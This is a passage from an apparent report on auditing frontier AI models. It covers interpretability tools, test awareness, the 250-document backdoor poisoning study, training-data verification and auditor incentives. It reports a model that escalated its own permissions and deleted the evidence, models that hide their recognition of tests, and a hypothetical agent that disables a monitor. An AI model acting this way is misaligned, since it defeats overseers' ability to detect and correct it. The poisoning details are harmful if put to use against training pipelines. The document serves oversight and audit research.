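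The training method can bias the results in either direction. Wang and colleagues studied 19 planted models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their original general knowledge (the correlation was 0.76). Many planted models have lost some of this knowledge, which could make a tool look worse than it would on one that hasn't. Training on documents also left traces of the planted subject in the activations even when the model was reading unrelated text, so a tool could look better than it is.

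### Models that recognise tests

Models can often detect tests and may then behave differently. Auditors have looked for signs of this in the reasoning that models write before they answer. This evidence has become less reliable, because models can now take a test into account without their written reasoning showing it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an activation reader to look for such silent recognition in Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the readings suggested the model had recognised the test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. In seven of these ten, it never said so in writing. The method is good for comparing evaluations but does not measure how strongly the model suspected a test, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

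A financial auditor has the same problem if the client knows which transactions will be in the sample. A manager who learns that the auditor checks only invoices above £10,000 can split a false invoice into several below that amount. The sample will be clean, but the usual calculation of what a clean sample proves will be wrong.

Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 1 per cent of all other sessions. An auditor who runs 300 tests without knowing this would expect a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The real chance is about 26 per cent, because the model fails to recognise only about 30 of the tests. If activation readings can show which tests the model recognised, the auditor can discard those and write more realistic ones. In the Opus 4.6 study, the model generally recognised fewer tests when the prompts were more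 realistic.

### What an auditor could report

A reading of a model's internals is too weak to support a finding against a developer on its own. Like a management representation, it should not replace other evidence. Readings are more useful for explaining behaviour that the auditor can already see. Bazzani and Mossing describe how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then deleted the evidence. Anyone with the logs could confirm the deletion, and the readings suggested that the model had done it to avoid detection.

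A search that finds nothing is harder to report. Auditing games help because they measure how often a method misses a fault known to exist, which financial auditors call detection risk. Suppose 10 out of every 100 models have a hidden goal. A method that finds 58 per cent of them, like the best tool in AuditBench, would miss about four. One that finds 22 per cent, the average for the hardest group of models in AuditBench, would miss about eight, so a clean result from it should hardly change a reader's opinion.

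An auditor could therefore write: "We searched for hidden goals with these tools, which found 58 per cent of planted goals in blind tests." The auditor should add how often the same tools reported hidden goals in models that had none, and that goals nobody planted may be harder or easier to find. The results so far don't support a statement that a model has no hidden goals. White-box access can still help, since the activation reader solved a game without the training data that earlier winners had needed.

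### Different models, different tools

A firm that audits banks can use much the same methods at each one. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists the lack of standard tools and metrics among the main obstacles to auditing AI. Activation readers make this worse because each one starts as a copy of a particular model and normally reads a single layer, so a new model may need a new reader.

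The choice of layer can also affect what an auditor finds. In the game with the planted goal, a reader placed just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while one placed two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the goal that connected them. An auditor who is not allowed to see the model's architecture, as METR is not at Anthropic, would probably depend on the developer to choose the layer and build the reader. The auditor could test the reader by having someone plant a secret behaviour in a copy of the model and seeing whether the reader helps to find it.

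Shared tools exist for open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and several finished readers, and Sheshadri and colleagues have released all their planted models and the agent. Early evidence suggests that one reader may serve several models. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that readings can be useful for models other than the one the reader was trained on. Outside auditors of closed models still need the developer's help to use any of these tools.

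### Keeping the weights safe

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, so every extra person with access adds to the risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could analyse the material and give the auditors a summary. That would protect the material, but the auditors would have to check the AI's work.

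Another option is a *secure interface*, through which auditors send instructions to the developer's computers, which run the analysis and return only the results. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the interface lets out at most one gigabyte a day, a thief would need almost three years to copy them. The limit would also restrict auditors who wanted raw activations. At 16 kilobytes per token per layer, one gigabyte holds the activations of about 60,000 tokens from a single layer, but it could hold about 500,000 written descriptions at two kilobytes each. The interface should therefore let auditors run their own tools on those computers and export only the output.

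On-site work has gone furthest in practice, with METR at Anthropic and Goodfire at OpenAI. Less is publicly documented about secure interfaces. AuditBench and the sandbagging game both used models whose weights anyone can download, so neither could test how well an auditor works through an interface that keeps weights secret.

### The cost of reading activations

Activation readers also need a lot of computing power. A description can be almost 500 tokens long, so reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript could mean generating nearly 5 million tokens. Auditors therefore have to sample tokens, and they can miss relevant passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens from each transcript. In one evaluation, the readings detected the model's suspicion that it was being tested less often than the model stated it openly, apparently because the random tokens missed the short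 passages where it did so.

Choosing the tokens well can reduce the computation needed. Torrielli and colleagues looked at 4.7 million readings from conversations that involved attempts to hijack a model or conceal something. On three of four sets of conversations, reading the most promising 5 per cent of tokens was almost as likely to reveal the threat as reading them all. The structure of the chat was usually the best guide to which tokens to read, and analysing it takes almost no computation.

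Bazzani and Mossing tried reading the average activation of neighbouring tokens. This worked well for invented results, which showed up throughout a passage, but badly for a secret word that appeared mostly at one point. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for might therefore read averages first, then single tokens wherever something seems odd.

Auditors will usually have to do this work on the developer's chips, because the weights cannot leave its computers. A developer that is short of computing power could undermine an audit by giving the auditor too little of it, even without refusing any requests. The contract should therefore guarantee the auditor a fixed amount of computing time, and the auditor should report how much of it the developer provided.

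## Training data as audit evidence

An auditor who finds a fault in a model can look for its cause in the training data. The auditor can also use the data to answer questions that no test of the finished model could answer, such as whether the developer had permission to use a book.

### Six kinds of data and their records

A model first learns from a very large collection of text and other material, then from smaller collections that teach it how to behave. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the system card for Claude 4 lists public web pages, non-public data from other companies, work by labelling firms and paid contractors, conversations from users who agreed, and data Anthropic made itself. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives a similar list. The table adds reinforcement learning tasks and shows the records each kind of data should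 leave.

| Kind of data | Records the developer should have | Who else may have a record |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Crawl logs, dated copies of pages | Website owners, public web archives |
| Licensed or purchased data | Contracts, invoices, the files as delivered | The seller |
| Users' conversations | Chat logs, consent settings | The user |
| Synthetic data (written by AI) | Prompts, the version of the model that wrote it | Usually nobody |
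| Human ratings | Instructions, the answers compared, the rater's choice | The labelling firm |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, scoring programs, each attempt and its score | Usually nobody |

An auditor can ask a publisher to confirm a licence, but synthetic data and reinforcement learning data are harder to check because the developer usually produces both in-house.

Some records exist only at a supplier. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly created by the labelling firm Surge AI, that lists websites gig workers should use or avoid when helping to improve Claude's answers. Such instructions affect what a model learns, so an auditor should request them from the labelling firm as well as the developer.

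### No agreed unit of account

Unlike a sale in accounting, a document in a training set has no standard definition. One developer may store a forum thread as a single document, while another stores each of its 40 posts separately. Developers also use different software to extract text from web pages and different filters to remove junk. Many then join or cut documents to make blocks of equal length, which can erase the original boundaries between documents.

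These differences persist partly because developers compete on the quality of their data and keep their methods secret. An auditor therefore has to adapt its search program to each developer. If two companies each report removing a million dangerous documents, the auditor cannot assume they removed similar amounts of text.

In 2021 Cihon and colleagues thought that documentation of training data and models might be the most mature method for certifying AI. Researchers had already proposed *datasheets*, standard questionnaires about where a dataset came from and how its makers cleaned it. But developers often see such paperwork as slow and optional, according to Verma and colleagues, so they often haven't filled in the datasheets that auditors could use. Verma and colleagues also report that labelling errors can go unnoticed, especially in data from outside suppliers.

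### What an auditor might check

If a developer claims that it obtained its data lawfully, the auditor can compare a sample of files with contracts, and crawl logs with the instructions for crawlers posted on each website on the day of the crawl. These checks establish the facts, but only a court can decide whether training on a copyrighted page without permission was legal.

If the developer claims to have excluded dangerous material, the auditor needs the filter, a list of what it removed and access to the remaining data. Suppose the original data included 2,000 documents on making nerve agents and the filter caught 95 per cent of them. The 100 it missed would be a tiny share of the data, but the model might still learn from them. To measure what share the filter catches, the auditor needs a separate set of documents that experts have labelled as dangerous or harmless.

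A third claim is that the model was not trained on the questions in a safety test. Suppose a model would get 60 per cent on a test of 500 questions without having trained on any of them. If 50 of the questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right, its score rises to 64 per cent. An auditor can search the data for the exact questions, and some test-makers include a unique string of characters to make this easier. Translated or reworded copies are harder to find. Synthetic data can also contain test material, since the model that generated it may have been trained on the test.

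To check a claim that reinforcement learning never rewarded a model for evading oversight, the auditor needs the scoring program's code, the model's attempts and their scores. The program might check only whether a task was finished, and so give full marks to a model that switched off a monitor to finish faster. If a model did this in 100 of 10 million attempts, a random sample of 3,000 would have only about a 3 per cent chance of including one. Searching the computer logs for times when a monitor went off could find all 100, and the auditor could then see whether they had earned higher scores than honest attempts.

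### The 250 poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much bad data it takes to change a model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) and added documents containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. These documents were meant to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does.

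Models of every size tested learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work with 100. The largest model was no harder to poison than the smallest, even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned share for the largest model at 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. The figure is correct. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000, and the whole set had 260 billion:

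420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent.

This is a share of tokens. It is also the share of documents if clean and poisoned documents have the same average length, which would mean about 155 million documents in total. By the 3/p rule, an auditor would have to read about 1.9 million random documents to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one poisoned document. At a minute per document, that would take one person more than 15 years of full-time work. By the same rule, an auditor would need to check 60 items to rule out a 5 per cent error rate in a company's accounts.

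The number also depends on where documents begin and end. If the clean documents were half as long, there would be twice as many, and the auditor would have to read about 3.7 million. An auditor who did draw a poisoned document might also mistake it for ordinary web junk.

### Why a small share can be material

A financial auditor can usually ignore a £500 error in a large company's accounts because it changes the profit by only £500. Training data has no such link between size and effect. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, and both models acquired the backdoor. For this attack, an auditor would do better to set the threshold for a material error as a number of documents that teach the same thing, somewhere between 100 and 250, than as a percentage of tokens.

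The number of documents needed for other behaviours may be different. Writing gibberish is simple to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training developers do before release. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the behaviour. Their largest model was also small by frontier developers' standards. The study also does not show that 250 technical papers would teach a model to design a weapon, which is presumably much harder to learn than a fixed response to a trigger.

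The same pattern held for *fine-tuning*, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Random sampling is more practical for datasets of this size. If 250 of 100,000 examples were poisoned, a sample of 1,200 would probably include at least one.

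### Searching everything for something

A computer can search all 155 million documents if the auditor can tell it what to look for. To find the backdoor in this study, it could look for an unusual phrase that appears in many unrelated documents and always comes just before gibberish. If the search wrongly flagged one clean document in 100,000, the auditor would have to read about 1,550 clean documents and, with luck, the 250 poisoned ones, which one person could do in a week.

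The auditor can also concentrate on the sources where an attacker could most easily add data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text that training sets take from Wikipedia. Pages that anyone can edit and files from a new supplier deserve a closer look, as unusual entries made shortly before the end of the year do in a financial audit.

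A colleague could test the search by adding 60 different backdoors to a copy of the data without telling the person who runs the search. If the search finds all 60, it probably misses fewer than 5 per cent of similar backdoors, but it may still miss a kind that nobody thought to plant. In a 2025 study, Bouaziz and colleagues trained a model to give chosen answers to secret prompts that were not in its training data. An auditor should therefore test the model as well as search the data.

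Auditors have one advantage over attackers, who have to act first. If the developer keeps the exact training data it used, an auditor can search it again years later with better tools.

### Did this data produce this model?

A search of the training data proves nothing if the developer gives the auditor a cleaned-up copy, the AI equivalent of keeping a second set of books. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term *proof of training data* for methods of showing that a particular dataset produced a particular model.

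In Choi and colleagues' method, the developer gives the auditor its data, its code and a series of *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The auditor could in principle repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers together. The method instead combines three checks that need less computing power.

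1. The developer calculates a hash of every document and uses these to generate both the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would produce a completely different order, so the developer cannot easily invent another dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
2. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that the developer says came just before it. For a document d and checkpoint W, the measure is

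   memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on d,

   where *loss* is how badly the model predicts a text. This number tends to jump just after the model trains on d and then fades.
3. Where something looks odd, the auditor repeats that stretch of training and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

The first two checks, using 1 per cent of the data, add about 1.3 per cent to the computation used in the original training, and repeating stretches of training adds more. In experiments on small language models, the checks exposed a developer that joined two training runs, made up checkpoints or skipped some of the data it claimed to have used.

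Secret additions are harder to catch, because the auditor cannot test for memorisation of a document they don't know about. A large addition changes the weights noticeably, but the smallest that Choi and colleagues tried in their main experiments was about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents. They accept that their method cannot yet detect backdoors or small copyright violations. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts become training data that nobody can know in advance. A developer could still record the hashes of the tasks and scoring programs before the run.

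### What has followed since 2023

Repeating part of a training run may not give exactly the same weights, because chips differ slightly in how they round numbers. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) addresses this by having the developer train at higher precision and record its rounding decisions for the auditor to copy. The records take up a lot of storage, and the method does not yet cover training spread across many machines, which is how developers train large models. The developer must also trust the auditor with the weights.

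Other researchers want to replace that trust with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let one party prove a statement without revealing anything else. *ZKPROV* (2025) says that proving the whole training process this way generally takes too much computation for large language models. It proposes a proof that takes less computation and ties a model to an authorised dataset, without checking how the training was carried out.

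In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also avoid proving the training itself. The developer first commits to a fixed set of weights. The auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. This makes it hard to swap in a different model for the audit. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the parts of the calculation that the researchers timed took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. But the result cannot establish where the model's knowledge came from, because a model that predicts a text about nerve agents well might have learned from that text or from a similar one.

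For now, an auditor needs the developer's records to know what data a frontier model was trained on. The best available test of those records would detect a large falsification more reliably than a small one.

### Guessing the data from the model

Authors and publishers usually cannot see a developer's records. Some try *membership inference*, judging from a model's answers whether a particular text was in its training data. If the model can complete a paragraph from a novel word for word, the paragraph was probably in its training data, but it may have come from a review that quoted it.

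It is also hard to measure how often such a test gives a false alarm, because the tester would need a second model that had the same training without the novel, and only the developer could make one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites a paper titled *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data*. A negative result is also weak evidence, because memorisation fades as training continues.

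Writers can get stronger evidence that a model was trained on their work if they prepare before publishing it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes how to hide invisible marks in documents before publication and later look for them in a model's output. If an author picks one of 1,000 possible marks at random, a model that was not trained on the marked documents has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of favouring that mark over the other 999. The technique is for fine-tuned models, and its marks are only required to survive ordinary processing, so a developer who tried to remove them might succeed. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a developer excludes the websites it says it excludes.

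### What developers have to publish

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must include.

| Kind of data | What the summary must disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Names and links |
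| Data from the developer's own crawlers | Crawler names, dates, types of content, and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of text or other content |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used any, and from which services |
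| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Everything else, including human ratings | A description |

The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

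The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, and it would be of limited use to a safety auditor. Developers do not have to disclose the proportions of different data. They report the amount of text as one of three bands, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The template has no field for the programs that score outputs in reinforcement learning. The AI Office does not check whether particular works were in the data.

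Developers have been slow to provide even this much. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI and Google published very brief descriptions, much like their earlier ones, when the rule took effect in 2025. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin now grades the summaries. When enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires a list of domains. Most also did not say which version of Common Crawl, a regularly updated public archive of web pages, they had used.

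A later count in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* found 80 summaries, and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. Pleias, a small French developer, got an A+ for both, so the template allows a good summary.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes its private datasets as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* has the same passage with a different model name. Anthropic (2026) writes in its summary for Claude Opus 5 that its crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data". These statements are so general that an auditor could hardly find them false. California also requires a summary, and OpenAI's *Training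 Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is similarly general, mentioning datasets with trillions of tokens.

### Access without handing over the data

An auditor needs to see more than the public does, but developers also have reasons to limit an auditor's access. A licence to train on a newspaper's archive may not allow the developer to share the archive with anyone else. How a developer combines its data is a trade secret, and text from users may include details about their health or their employer's plans. Brundage and colleagues include summaries of training data in their list of access types, but they mention the data itself only when defining the most complete access to a model.

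As with model weights, the auditor can work on the developer's computers instead of taking a copy of the training data. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer might hand over only hashes and make the data itself available on a secure cluster with no outside connection. The hashes would reveal almost nothing about the documents, but the auditor could use them to confirm that the data on the cluster is the data the developer declared. Someone would still have to read the documents that a search flags, but could do so on the developer's premises.

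Privacy protections can also remove evidence that auditors need. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* explains that the company separates chats from users' IDs before using them. This is good for users, but an auditor who finds a chat in the training data can no longer look up whether its author agreed. The date also matters because, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Anthropic could use chats only if users opted in until 25 September 2025, and since then has been able to use them unless users opt out.

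An auditor could test whether Anthropic keeps chats out of its training data when users refuse permission, without reading anyone's conversations. The auditor could open 60 ordinary accounts, switch off permission to train on their chats, and mention a different invented phrase in each. The auditor would have to avoid sending feedback or writing anything that might trigger a safety review, because Anthropic may still use those chats. When Anthropic next prepares its training data, the auditor could search it for the 60 phrases. Finding none would suggest that Anthropic respects the setting at least 95 per cent of the time, provided that nobody there knew which accounts belonged to the auditor.

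## Who pays the auditor and who acts on the report

An auditor who finds a fault in a model or its training data may have reasons not to report it. Even an honest report changes little unless someone who reads it can put pressure on the developer.

### Why an auditor might be lenient

In most financial audits the company under examination pays the auditor. An auditor who upsets the managers may lose next year's fee and any other work the company offers. But leniency can also be expensive if the truth comes out, because other clients may leave and investors may sue. For an auditor who cares only about money, leniency pays when

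value of keeping the client > chance of exposure × loss if exposed.

Suppose keeping a client is worth £5 million in future profits to an auditor, and being exposed for leniency would cost the auditor £100 million. Leniency pays if the chance of exposure is below 5 per cent. If the client also offers consulting work that will bring another £5 million, that threshold rises to 10 per cent.

In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, Andersen discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. Fox News (2015) reports that it decided to, estimating that the fees could reach $100 million a year and judging that it could manage the risks. Andersen's chief auditor on the account received a memo with instructions to look further into whether the SEC would accept Enron's partnerships, which were hiding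 debts and losses. He later told congressional investigators that nobody had done so. In November, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by $586 million, and it went bankrupt the following month.

The scandal also destroyed Andersen, putting 28,000 people out of work, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. Andersen had risked the whole firm for a client that brought in less than 1 per cent of its revenue of about $9 billion a year. One likely reason is that the partner in charge of a huge client depends on that client far more than the firm does. The punishment came too late for Enron's 59,000 shareholders, who lost nearly all their money. Congress has since banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but those companies still pay for the audit.

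### What happened when borrowers began to pay

S&P used to charge investors for its bond ratings. In July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's had done four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P still charged investors, but they rose after the change until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy should have raised both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why the difference disappeared.

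S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, according to a 2011 summary by Jiang, Stanford and Xie. The increase lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

This pattern is hard to explain without the fees, but it doesn't prove that the new ratings were less accurate. The study compared S&P's ratings with Moody's, not with later defaults, so S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that charging issuers gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even in the 2008 crisis, mortgage securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. However, ratings can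 rank securities correctly and still understate the risk of all of them.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to change an auditor's incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the regulator. The rules already included popular safeguards, such as limiting an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and letting the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports.

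These safeguards were not enough. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently making up their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was 473 plants in two industrial regions. They chose about half at random and changed the rules for those plants in four ways:

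1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not look for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, which the researchers called *back-checks*.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

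Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent were over it. The auditors' false readings tended to be just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

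| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Smoke readings reported at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke readings in that range according to the engineers | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The fall was therefore not simply the result of the new system attracting more honest auditors.

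About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped.

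The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times.

Duflo and colleagues could not measure the effect of each change separately, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the change in pay helped. The researchers doubt that higher fees alone would have done much, since unchecked auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. But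 the experiment lasted only two years, and given more time the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors.

Some of this would be difficult to copy for AI. Two engineers who sample the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers. A second evaluator could likewise rerun a refusal test on a saved copy of a model, but could not easily back-check a judgment that a company manages its risks well. Random assignment also works better with hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms than with a handful of developers and a few capable assessors. An AI assessor also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where auditors need that time.

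### What AI assessors depend on

Some AI assessors take no fees from developers but still need access to their models. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the developers' models. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, tests that used 100 billion tokens would otherwise cost $1 million. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder described a looser rule, under which METR could accept donations from developers' employees who were not senior decision-makers. Barnes wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free access to models as another example.

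Access may give assessors an even stronger reason to be lenient than money does. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her they must be careful because they want developers to let them back in. An accountant who loses one client can look for another among thousands of companies, but an AI assessor who loses access to one frontier developer has only a few others to study, and they may be wary of an assessor known for harsh reports.

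Other assessors have developers as clients or business partners. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate its models, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group that would train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. If the joint business group is worth far more to Accenture than the evaluation fee, the conflict resembles Andersen's at Enron. Epoch AI, a research non-profit that tests AI models, built its FrontierMath test with money from OpenAI, which also got access to most of the problems.

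Donations avoid these conflicts but can create others. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a single gift of $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. An organisation that relies so heavily on one donor could struggle if that donor lost interest. Donors can also have a stake in a developer. METR has received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the wealth of Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. There is no sign that this has affected METR's work, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports.

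A developer that controls publication can also distort an assessor's findings. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a consulting firm's audit of HireVue, which sells hiring software, as an example. The paper concludes that auditors need independence in how they are chosen as well as how they are paid.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking developers to use assessors with full editorial control. The signatories also want each developer to give several groups the same access as its own safety staff. A developer would then find it harder to punish one group for a critical report, because the others could still investigate and publish their findings.

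### Four other ways to pay

Alternatively, every frontier developer could pay a levy into a common fund, and somebody else could choose the auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money in this way. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A levy would stop developers from cutting an auditor's fee after a bad report, but they could still cut the auditor's access. If the levy were voluntary, the largest developers could also threaten to stop paying.

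A regulator could instead pay auditors from its own budget and assign them to developers. But a government that wants its country's companies to lead in AI may not welcome a report that delays a new model, and it could respond by cutting the regulator's budget. Scholl's objection that assigned auditors have less reason to develop better tests also applies, although the regulator could pay bonuses for finding new problems.

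Insurers have a better reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Since 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler company has inspected the boilers it insures. But an insurer cares about the losses its policies cover, which may be a small part of the harm. It may also keep its findings secret so that rival insurers can't use them.

The last option is for customers or investors to pay. Each would be tempted to let others pay and then use the results, as with analysts' research. They may also want the audit to reach a particular conclusion. For example, investors who own a bond benefit from a high rating, while those who have bet on a fall in its price (a *short* position) benefit from a low one.

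Tang, Peytcheva and Li (2018) tested this in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, with graduate business students acting as rating analysts. The students gave companies higher ratings when an important client owned the investment and lower ones when the client had bet against it. This bias was weaker when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to spot it. Students may be easier to sway than professionals, but regulators have had the same worry about a real agency, Egan-Jones, which investors paid. Egan-Jones had told the SEC that it didn't know whether its clients had bet on or against particular securities. In 2013 the SEC found that the agency's staff did know in some cases, and that its founder had received such information at least three times.

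A customer who has built a product on one company's model may prefer not to hear that the model is unsafe, while a rival developer would gladly pay for an unfavorable report. A fund with many contributors and randomly chosen auditors would probably be least affected by these pressures, but it would still need a rule that developers cannot refuse access to an auditor they dislike.

### What insurers can do with a report

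Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could shut down a plant. Insurers have the milder power to charge risky customers more or refuse to cover them.

Tomei and colleagues note that when insurers raised their prices for commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, some owners replaced their roofs to get a better rate. Insurance against cyberattacks has likewise encouraged companies to improve their security. But insurers have long records of how roofs fail and know much less about AI. Many of their customers may also rely on the same model. If 1,000 customers each have $1 million of cover and a 1 per cent annual chance of a total loss, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million a year. If they all use one faulty model, the insurer could owe $1 billion in a week.

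Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from business policies. An exclusion can give companies more reason to be careful about which AI systems they buy, because they have to bear their own losses. But the insurer then no longer needs to find out whether those systems are safe.

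The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, takes the opposite approach. It has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and combines audits against it with insurance. This gives companies that sell agents a reason to pass the audit, and the insurer a reason to care whether the audit was any good. The arrangement suits frequent, limited losses, such as those from an agent that gives customers wrong refunds or leaks their data. The standard is mainly for products built on AI models, so it covers much less of what happens inside the companies that train the models.

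An insurer's financial interest in preventing damage also stops at the policy limit. Suppose a policy pays at most $50 million, and a disaster that would cause $10 billion of damage has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year. The insurer expects to pay $50,000 a year, while the expected damage is $10 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $5 million of expected damage a year but save the insurer only $25,000, so the insurer would have little reason to cut the premium by more than that.

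### What customers and governments can do

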